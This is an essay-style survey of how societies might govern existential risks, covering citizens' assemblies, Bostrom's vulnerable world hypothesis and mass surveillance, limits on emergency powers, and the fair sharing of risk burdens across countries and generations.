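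In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. In a referendum the next year, 66 per cent of voters agreed. France's convention on climate change was less successful. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", and its 150 members made 149 of them by June 2020. He immediately rejected three, the government weakened many others, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly probably had more effect because a binding public vote followed it.

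The closest precedent for dangerous research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for combining the DNA of different organisms. Residents feared that new germs might escape, so the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, mostly non-scientists. In January 1977, after months of testimony from both sides, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council wrote these safeguards into law. The mostly lay board had neither panicked nor simply deferred to the experts. But no assembly has the authority over laboratories worldwide that the council had over Harvard's.

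Organisers tried the method worldwide in 2021, when a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed the climate online and presented a declaration at the Glasgow climate summit. More than a third of the seats in such a lottery go to people from China and India, a very different balance from the research centres Cremer and Kemp describe. No government had to respond to the declaration.

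Cremer and Kemp expect democratic decisions to be wiser as well as fairer. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually more able. In that model, members can recognise a better answer once someone proposes it. Nobody can check estimates of the chance of extinction in this way, so the result is weak evidence that an assembly would estimate it well. An assembly is better placed to decide which risks are worth taking, and for what benefits, after experts have explained where their estimates come from and why they disagree.

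Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safeguard against extreme remedies, since voters are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices many of them for a distant future. The same self-interest could lead voters to neglect people not yet born, who have no seat in any assembly. Whoever writes the briefing has considerable power over the result, because even a short reminder changed how participants judged extinction in experiments by Schubert and his colleagues. Opponents of each proposal should have an equal chance to write part of the briefing.

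### How much time there is

The right procedure depends mainly on how long people can safely wait.

| Time available | Example | Who can act first | How to widen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Missiles that may be on their way | Officials on duty, under existing rules | Debate the rules beforehand, and require the legislature's consent to any first strike |
| Days or weeks | A fast-spreading epidemic | The government, after an expert alarm | Publish the evidence and hold a vote within days |
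| Years | Mirror bacteria or solar geoengineering | Nobody needs to act alone, except to pause the work | Hold citizens' assemblies, then pass laws and negotiate treaties |

People who disagree about governing AI often disagree about where it belongs in this table. Those who expect a dangerous system within weeks will want a government to have powers ready, while others who expect slow progress will see no reason to bypass a parliament. AI companies usually have the best evidence on this. Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that pharmaceutical and aviation companies already have similar duties, so a government can demand this information without declaring an emergency.

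## Setting limits on surveillance, coercion and emergency powers

A society must decide what an emergency permits and when it has to end, regardless of who declares it. Many arguments for strict limits concern terrorism or ordinary epidemics, which society can survive. The case for intrusive measures is much stronger if a few people could cause a disaster that society could not survive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

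In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people cannot put a drawn ball back.

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on physics research would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret, and people would hide glass and batteries if the authorities tried to confiscate them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000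 people.

His argument depends on three features of the present world, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad.

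Easy bombs are only one example. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or millions of people might profit from small acts that together ruin the climate. Scientists might also accidentally destroy civilisation with an experiment they had good reason to think was safe.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particularly dangerous research. Changing people's motives would achieve little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number is equally likely to lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only about 7.5 per cent of the time, and Bostrom puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent.

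The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to officers, who can question the wearer or send police. At $140 per person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Global governance would also be needed, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in one country that refused to monitor its citizens. It would also have to stop states from using weapons capable of such destruction themselves.

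Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler could switch on.

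Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and he lists ways they could go wrong, including despots using surveillance to prevent rebellion and a world government never allowing anyone to try an alternative. A comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* cites these reservations to dispute the essay's claim that Bostrom offers a one-size-fits-all remedy. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone.

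### Errors and missed attackers

A system that watches everyone will make many mistakes even if it is very accurate. Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of 8,000 plotters each year and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Officers could clear most of the innocent people, but they would have to examine about 22,000 alarms a day. Bostrom expects that after the loss of several cities the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

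The system would also miss 80 plotters. Civilisation might survive if each could destroy one city, but might not if any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions. Even at 99.99 per cent accuracy, the system would still have a 55 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 8,000. If controls on equipment left only eight plotters with the means to attack, the chance of missing one would fall below 1 in 1,000. Surveillance therefore works much better when combined with measures that make the weapon hard to build, and those measures usually intrude on far fewer people.

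Officials could also abuse the system by searching for political opponents instead of plotters. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it, and giving each body only the information it needs. These safeguards would help against a corrupt officer or a rogue agency, but much less against a government able to replace the heads of all those bodies. People living in fear of such a government might also be more likely to turn to violence.

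### Permanent despotism

A world government set up to prevent catastrophe could itself be catastrophic if it became totalitarian. In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of such a government emerging is about 0.5 per cent a century.

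Caplan argued in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who share the founders' beliefs. While freer countries exist, a regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem as the main technical one. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it.

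The forum article *Stable totalitarianism* expresses less concern, because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then making its dominance last. But a worldwide surveillance system would make both steps easier, so a risk estimate for today's world may be too low for a world with such a system.

Suppose a world police force would cut the chance of an unrecoverable pandemic this century from 3 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of permanent despotism from 0.5 to 1 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the force would be worth having. It would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of despotism to 2 per cent instead. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but anyone who proposes such a force should estimate its effect on both risks.

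Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the loss of 15 per cent of the world's population. Humanity could probably recover from that, but by definition it could not recover from permanent despotism. Someone who gives existential risks priority should therefore be reluctant to accept surveillance that risks despotism in order to prevent a disaster of that size. The case for surveillance is stronger if people would rediscover the same weapon after every recovery, as Bostrom expects in his story of easy bombs.

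### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a different justification for overriding rights in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thinks soldiers must not deliberately kill civilians, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and worse than ordinary military defeat, something as terrible as the destruction or enslavement of a whole community.

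Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. Early in the Second World War, a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain could strike Germany itself only with bombers. Walzer thinks bombing civilians may have been defensible then, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and the danger had receded. Most of the civilian deaths came after that point. He also holds that leaders who override the rule against attacking civilians in an emergency still bear guilt.

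Extinction easily meets the condition about what is at stake. Because it threatens everyone, it also avoids the common objection that Walzer gives states a privilege he denies to other groups. Imminence is harder to establish. In 1940 the German army was already in France, whereas the pathogen that planners fear may never be built. Walzer did not require certainty that Britain would lose. But if a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe were enough, some hazard would nearly always justify overriding rights.

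When Walzer wrote about nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten to kill millions of civilians, he concluded that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition and that deterrence might be defensible because there was no practical alternative. But he also thought states had a duty to look for a way out, even at some risk. Applied to engineered pathogens, this duty would require a government that monitors its citizens to work on vaccines and air filters that would make the monitoring unnecessary.

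The comparison with deterrence is limited because a state never carries out its threat if deterrence works, while a surveillance system intrudes on people every day even when it works. Walzer's doctrine could justify a short, harsh response to a known plot that threatened humanity, but it only weakly supports a permanent system aimed at plots that might exist.

### Floyd's conditions for just securitisation

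Rita Floyd, who studies international security, has adapted conditions from the ethics of war that also cover how emergency measures end. Her *Symposium introduction* summarises the theory, which comes from her book *The Morality of Security*. She uses "securitisation" to mean the exceptional measures themselves, which most reasonable people would reject in normal times.

Suppose that after a failed attack with a synthetic virus, governments propose a treaty on DNA synthesis. It would require every company and laboratory that makes DNA to send each sequence to a world office. Its agents could search laboratories without a warrant and hold suspects for 14 days without charge. The table applies Floyd's eleven conditions to this proposal.

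| Stage | Floyd's condition | The DNA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | An objective threat endangers survival with a sufficiently high probability | Passes only if someone could really make a pathogen that dangerous; the failed attack proves intent but not ability |
| Starting | What the measures protect is worth protecting, because it meets basic human needs or is a human being | Passes |
| Starting | Those in charge sincerely intend to protect it | Fails if a state joins in order to copy foreign drug research |
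| Starting | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, counting only protection from this threat | Catching makers of illegal drugs does not count as a benefit |
| Starting | The measures are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives | Doubtful if companies could screen orders themselves nearly as well |
| Conduct | The measures address only this threat | The office may check sequences but not read scientists' private messages |
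| Conduct | The measures are effective and do the least harm possible | Warrantless searches fail if a judge could issue a warrant within an hour |
| Conduct | Officials respect core rights, including freedom from torture and arbitrary detention | Detention for 14 days without charge fails |
| Ending | The measures stop once the threat, and any related new one, has been neutralised | Unclear, because the knowledge needed for an attack will not disappear |
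| Ending | Officials announce the end and stop the measures at once | The office loses its powers and deletes its records |
| Ending | Officials repair the damage so that the emergency does not return | Governments compensate laboratories and people wrongly searched |

Monitoring sequences could pass these tests, but detention could not, and searches probably could not either. Without detention and searches, the scheme would resemble the rules that many countries already apply to buyers of explosives, and governments could adopt it through ordinary law. False alarms would also do less damage. If customers placed ten million orders a year and the office wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would have 10,000 harmless orders to check, most of which would need only a telephone call.

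Floyd omits two conditions familiar from the ethics of war. She does not require a legitimate authority, because groups other than states may also defend themselves. This is a serious gap for a worldwide scheme, which one powerful state could try to impose on everyone. She also does not require emergency measures to be a last resort. She permits them when they have a better chance of success than ordinary politics, and considers them a duty once ordinary politics has failed.

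It is also hard to say how likely a threat must be. In a student thesis, Rataj objects that Floyd's theory depends on identifying real threats, although judgements about them are highly uncertain. Floyd answers that people should judge by the evidence available at the time. This works for a spreading epidemic, but it doesn't settle what to do about a hazard when nobody can defend an estimate of its probability.

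The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd, argues that officials in an emergency will have no time to apply her tests and may deny that the tests apply to them. This objection is strong when a crisis is sudden, but existential hazards such as engineered pathogens have been foreseen for years, so legislators could apply most of the tests in advance.

### What happens to democracies in emergencies

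About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have explicit emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), so researchers can compare many countries. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they combined ratings of how democratic each country was with two sources on declared emergencies, and controlled for influences such as economic development and inequality.

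They found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency, and later revised the figure to 75 per cent. If the normal chance of decline were 2 per cent a year, it would be 3.2 or 3.5 per cent during an emergency. Most democracies would therefore get through a year of emergency without declining, but an emergency lasting decades would be much more dangerous. At 3.5 per cent a year, the chance of decline within thirty years is about 66 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at the normal rate.

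The study does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare emergencies for that purpose, and a coup attempt or civil war could cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Either explanation is a reason to limit emergency powers, because a leader who wants to weaken democracy will use whatever powers the law provides.

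The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey also links emergencies to faster democratic erosion. The comparison covers only five selected countries, so it cannot establish how often emergencies do no lasting harm. South Korea is an example of a legislature stopping an emergency. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past soldiers and voted 190 to 0 to end it, and he lifted it within about six hours of declaring it.

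### Covid-19 measures

The pandemic led many countries to adopt emergency measures at about the same time. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from early in the pandemic, rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. Its opening example was Hungary, whose parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely from 30 March 2020. Parliament ended this in June, but the government later declared further emergencies, including one in 2022 over the war in Ukraine, which it repeatedly renewed.

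Amanda Edgell and her colleagues examined how governments in 144 countries responded to Covid. They recorded seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discriminatory measures, abusive enforcement, restrictions on the media and emergency measures with no time limit. Countries whose governments committed more violations did not have lower Covid death rates, which suggests that the violations brought no clear health benefit. This does not mean that lockdowns failed, because a lockdown that respected democratic standards did not count as a violation.

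An April 2020 post on Verfassungsblog predicted that many emergency laws, such as those allowing phone tracking, would outlast the crisis. The results were mixed. Singapore's government had promised to use its contact-tracing data only against the virus, but in January 2021 it disclosed that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes. Britain closed its main tracing app for England and Wales in 2023. Its Coronavirus Act required a Commons vote every six months. These votes were a weak check, since members renewed the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020. But the Act also had a two-year limit, and most of the temporary powers still in force ended on schedule in March 2022.

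### Measures that outlasted September 2001

Expiry dates worked less well in the United States. The Patriot Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks, set 16 surveillance powers to expire in December 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two, including a power to demand business records. The National Security Agency used that power to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

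In 2014, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. An expiry date had given Congress several chances to stop it earlier, but many members had voted without knowing how the agency was using the power. An expiry date is therefore a much better safeguard if an independent body has to report on the results before each vote.

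International measures can be even harder to end. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required all member states to make financing terrorism a crime and set up a committee to monitor them. Later resolutions required states to collect airline passenger data and create biometric databases. In the symposium on Floyd's book, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras argues that these measures were never meant to be temporary. Some of the UN bodies involved have mandates that expire, but they are always renewed.

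De Londras sees a problem for theories that focus on exceptional measures. A government can write a sweeping power into permanent law, say it is not an emergency measure, and so avoid the tests that emergency measures must meet. Paul Roe, another contributor, points out that a legislature can also approve harmful policies after full debate. Limits should therefore depend on what a power allows officials to do to people, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency.

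### Climate change as a security issue

Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, accepts that emergency politics is dangerous. He adds that a national security approach could make climate change worse, because governments would prepare to defend themselves against other states and adapt to warming at home instead of cooperating to reduce emissions. But he thinks that calling a danger a security issue gives it a claim on money and effort that it would not otherwise have, and that climate change deserves this priority.

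His solution is to speak of "global security", with humanity as what is protected, and to choose measures that suit the threat. He wants the Security Council involved because it can bind all member states and is not limited to sanctions and force. As evidence, he cites its resolutions on drug trafficking and terrorism. The terrorism resolutions show that the Council can make states act together, but de Londras's account of them shows that such measures can become permanent and hard to challenge.

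Martin's proposal is easier to defend if it concerns money and treaties rather than coercive powers, because secrecy and detention without trial would do little to cut emissions. Bostrom similarly argues that in his imagined case of much worse warming, governments would not need to watch everyone. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Climate change can therefore have a strong claim to priority without justifying emergency surveillance.

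### A checklist for emergency measures

Anyone proposing an intrusive measure against an existential risk should be able to answer these questions before it begins:

1. Is it necessary? The proposal should name the step towards disaster that the measure would block, and explain why a less intrusive measure would not block it nearly as well. For engineered pathogens, this means comparing general surveillance with controls on DNA suppliers and laboratories.
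2. Is it proportionate? The estimate of harm should include innocent people wrongly flagged, misuse by a later government and any added chance of permanent despotism. Equipment that is built but switched off should count too, because someone else may switch it on.
3. Who reviews it? Reviewers should have access to secret records, and the officials they review should not be able to dismiss them. They should publish the number of people affected, the errors found and the attacks prevented.
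4. When does it expire? The powers should lapse unless legislators vote to keep them after reading the review, and each renewal should be harder to obtain. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of its members, later ones need 60 per cent, and none may last more than three months.
5. What condition would end it sooner? "When the threat is over" is too vague for a danger that may never disappear. The DNA office might lose its special powers once countries could detect a new pathogen within a week and supply protective masks to all essential workers, and an independent body should decide whether they had reached that point.

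## Sharing the burdens and the remaining risk fairly

Even a well-chosen precaution burdens someone and leaves some risk in place. Planners who pick the option with the lowest total loss can still treat people unfairly, because the total does not show who bears the loss. They also need to ask who creates the risk, who is exposed to it, who pays to prevent it, and whose present needs must wait. The table gives rough answers for three hazards.

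| | Climate change | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | Mainly rich countries and rich households | Laboratories that make or study dangerous organisms, and any attackers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Who is exposed? | Everyone, but poor people in hot countries most | Everyone, but people without hospitals or vaccines most | Everyone, if people lose control of a system |
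| Who pays for prevention? | Taxpayers, energy users and workers in fossil fuels | Laboratories, DNA suppliers and their customers | Developers, and people who would have gained from faster progress |
| Whose present needs wait? | People who still lack electricity | Patients with common diseases, if research money moves to rare threats | People whom today's systems harm, if regulators look only at future ones |

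*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* describes a similar set of questions, devised by Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson. One, for example, is how much the people exposed to a risk benefit from it. These questions are useful for existential risks because people can often answer them without knowing the probability of disaster.

### Justifying a risk to each person

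Statistical managers usually accept a risk if the total benefit exceeds the total expected loss. Hansson objects that this lets one person's gain offset another's risk. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. As *Gain-of-Function Research* explains, he thinks others may override this right only if the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that benefits the exposed person. For instance, drivers endanger strangers without asking, but nearly everyone gains from a system that allows driving.

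Suppose a chemical plant would earn its owners $10 million a year and expose each of 500 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The expected loss is 0.05 deaths a year, or $710,000 at the current American value of a statistical life, so a statistical manager approves the plant. On Hansson's principle, the owners' profit does not count as a reason for the neighbours to accept the danger. The neighbours might still benefit from the system if they use goods from plants that endanger other people, but not if they live near all the plants and other people get all the goods.

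The principle is demanding for anyone who creates an existential risk. If an AI company's system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a farmer in Malawi faces the same danger as the shareholders. The company would have to show that the farmer also gains, perhaps through cheaper medicine.

But the principle could also permit too much. If the farmer expects to live another 40 years, a 1 per cent chance of death shortens the farmer's expected life by 0.4 years. Medicine that adds more than five months would leave the farmer better off on average, and if everyone gained as much, the company could justify a 1 per cent chance of extinction to each person alive. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* points out that it should matter whether ten people or ten million face the same small risk. Planners therefore have reason to use Hansson's principle alongside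 a calculation of the total loss, including what humanity would lose if everyone died together.

### When equal risk makes catastrophe more likely

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that spreading a risk equally, which seems fair, can conflict with avoiding catastrophe. Suppose an activity will kill one person on average in a group of 100. The table compares four ways of distributing the risk.

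| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Two or more die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named person bears it all | 100% for that person, 0% for the rest | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A lottery selects one person | 1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone faces a separate 1% risk | 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Everyone faces the same 1% risk | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1%, and then all 100 die |

Moving from the first arrangement to the third makes the risk equal but creates a 26 per cent chance of several deaths. A case with two people shows why. If their risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of the two risks, which for a given total is largest when the risks are equal. Risks of 80 and 20 per cent give a 16 per cent chance of two deaths, while two risks of 50 per cent give 25 per cent. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines that the two people are the only doctors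 in a remote village. Sharing the danger equally between them makes the village more likely to lose both.

The lottery avoids the conflict because everyone has the same chance and only one person dies. Military drafts by lottery work roughly like this. Keeney's proof does not account for this option because it concerns planners who judge outcomes only by the number of deaths, and to them the lottery is no better than naming a victim. The proof also assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that when risks are dependent, a more equal distribution can make a catastrophe either more or less likely. For example, a navigation system could make bad drivers nearly as safe as good ones, but a single software bug might then crash every car on the same day.

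Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk, and some people may prefer to share a fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, none of them is likely to be left grieving. That is a good reason for a family to share a risk but not for the whole species to do so, because other people live on after a family dies and nobody would after extinction.

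Surveys do not show a general wish to avoid large disasters. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to separate risks for everyone. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from such studies, of which 13 favour accepting the chance of a larger disaster, three favour avoiding it and three are mixed. One explanation is that people dislike condemning anyone to certain death. Most of the questions concerned fewer than 1,000 lives and all were hypothetical, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction.

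Keeney's conflict arises in practice when a government builds a refuge. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a refuge for 10,000 people would let humanity survive. Expected deaths fall by only 100, and the risk becomes unequal because only the people inside are safe. A worldwide lottery would give each person a 1 in 800,000 chance of a place. But the survivors would need doctors, engineers and farmers, and a government that pays for a refuge will probably favour its own citizens. It could hold a separate lottery for each skill and open them to people from other countries, which would keep some of the fairness while still giving the survivors the skills they need.

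### The global justice argument

Natalie Jones argues that researchers misunderstand global risks if they ignore inequality. Her chapter, *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, appears in *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023). Her title refers to the field's early focus on individuals who cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. Later work paid more attention to institutions, but Jones finds that it still tends to describe climate change as the combined effect of everybody's choices.

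Her figures show how unequal those choices were. The United States produced about 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and Britain another 22 per cent. India, Africa and South America produced about 3 per cent each. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's population caused 52 per cent of emissions and the poorest half caused 7 per cent, so emissions per person were about 37 times as high in the richest tenth. The countries that emitted least are often the most vulnerable, and have the least money to protect themselves.

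How governments divide the cost of prevention therefore matters greatly. If they raised $100 billion in proportion to those past emissions, the United States would pay about $25 billion and India $3 billion. If they raised it equally per person, the United States would pay about $4 billion and India $18 billion. National shares can also be misleading, because some households in poor countries are rich and some in rich countries are poor.

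Precautions can harm poor people too. Jones describes hydroelectric dams that forced communities from their homes, and ethanol subsidies that turned food crops into fuel and raised food prices. Governments can avoid some such harm by, for example, retraining miners or choosing other sources of energy.

She also argues that fairness makes agreement easier. In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which developed countries should take the lead. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country makes a pledge, and many poorer countries make part of theirs conditional on foreign support. Jones blames decades of deadlock largely on rich countries that wanted everyone to cut emissions but did not offer to help pay.

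The history supports her only in part. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would bind rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. A division of burdens that poorer countries find fair may fail because rich countries reject it. But poorer countries can also refuse to take part, and for hazards such as engineered pathogens, everyone could be left exposed if a few countries stay out.

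The argument from responsibility applies well to AI, since a few companies create the risk and could pay for safeguards. It does not apply to asteroids, which nobody causes, so the better reason for rich countries to pay more there is that they can afford it.

### Catastrophes that colonised peoples have already suffered

Some critics argue that the definition of existential risk is itself unjust. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to Bostrom's requirement that a disaster threaten all of humanity. In 2002 he classified a genocide that wipes out a people as a "local terminal risk", giving the destruction of several Native American nations as an example. In a later essay he remarked that the world wars and the Holocaust hardly show on a graph of world population. Schuster and Woods do not accuse him of denying the suffering,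 but they think treating humanity as a single number hides it.

Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the breakdown of their cultures. After Europeans arrived in 1492, the population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90 per cent in little over a century. Many of those peoples never recovered, even though the global population did.

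When people use the narrow definition only to classify disasters by size, its defenders can reasonably say that it doesn't imply smaller disasters are unimportant, just as doctors who distinguish fatal diseases from others don't dismiss blindness. This defense fails when planners use the definition to decide what to fund, because a plan can then count as a success if any group survives, whichever peoples are lost.

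Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide is existential in Bostrom's sense, because its perpetrators try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. This seems to stretch the definition too far. Most genocidal regimes have fallen, and the loss of one people, however terrible, does not usually prevent the rest of humanity from having a good future. A permanent worldwide genocidal regime would qualify under the definitions that include lost potential.

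Whyte's point has a practical use that does not depend on the definition. Planners need to know how people preserve their language, law and farming after losing most of their population, and the ancestors of some communities did this. Schuster and Woods found no sign that existential risk researchers had studied these experiences.

### People who do not exist yet

Supporters of existential risk work can reply that future generations are even easier to overlook than today's poor, because people not yet born cannot consent to a risk, vote on it or sue anyone afterwards. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but the commissioner can only advise and criticise public bodies, not overrule them.

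People can compensate their descendants for some harms. A $1 billion fund that grows by 2 per cent a year above inflation will be worth about $7.2 billion in a century, which could pay for sea walls or new farmland. But no fund could make up for extinction, or for a lasting collapse in which money no longer buys anything.

Hansson's principle gives limited help here. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so the risk-takers owe them no justification. If humanity survives a collapse, later generations will exist, but Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would have produced different people. Those born after the collapse cannot say that a different policy would have made them better off, because they would not have lived at all.

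Most people think it would be wrong to leave future generations a ruined world. One explanation is that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. Bostrom's calculation of lost future lives relies on this idea. Philosophers who think that only harm to actual people matters reject it, but they can still oppose extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

Even if future people have a full claim, today's poor should not necessarily bear the burden of meeting it. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people are now. Asking a family without clean water to make sacrifices for those future people would transfer resources from poor to rich. The claims of future generations better justify taxing people who are already well off. A planner who gives survival lexical priority would have no limit on what to ask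 of the poor, and could make every present need wait.

### Does existential risk crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Critics who take this view fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, surveillance and job losses.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, *PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe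 made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. But the experiments measured the concern people stated shortly after reading some headlines, whereas a minister with one bill to put before parliament, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose which risks to address.

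Schuster and Woods also searched the Scopus database in March 2020 and found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 7,166 on "genocide". This is little evidence that research on extinction has displaced research on genocide. In JSTOR, however, they found more results for human extinction than for genocide (66,809 against 43,926), so the comparison depends heavily on how a database handles the search. The counts also can't be used to test their main complaint, which is that specialists in existential risk ignore the work on genocide.

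Budgets for preventing existential risks have often been too small to displace much other spending. Ord noted in 2020 that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That could change if governments followed advice to spend more. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States up to $40 billion a year, nearly two thirds of what it gave in official aid in 2024.

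There are also signs that security can displace other aims. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though other regulators still deal with discrimination. In the same month the government decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. That money was for national security rather than for protecting humanity, but the decision shows how a government that feels threatened may fund security by cutting aid.

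Planners can reduce the conflict by choosing measures that serve both purposes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, describe existential risk as a product:

*existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

Risk can be treated as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is how far the two come into contact. Some scholars think that researchers concentrate too much on spectacular hazards and neglect vulnerability and exposure. Halving any of the three factors halves the risk, so planners can choose to reduce the one that also helps people now. A laboratory network that detects cholera this year may detect an engineered virus later. Some measures, such as guarding an advanced AI system from theft, offer little immediate benefit, and their supporters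 have to argue openly that they are worth what they displace.

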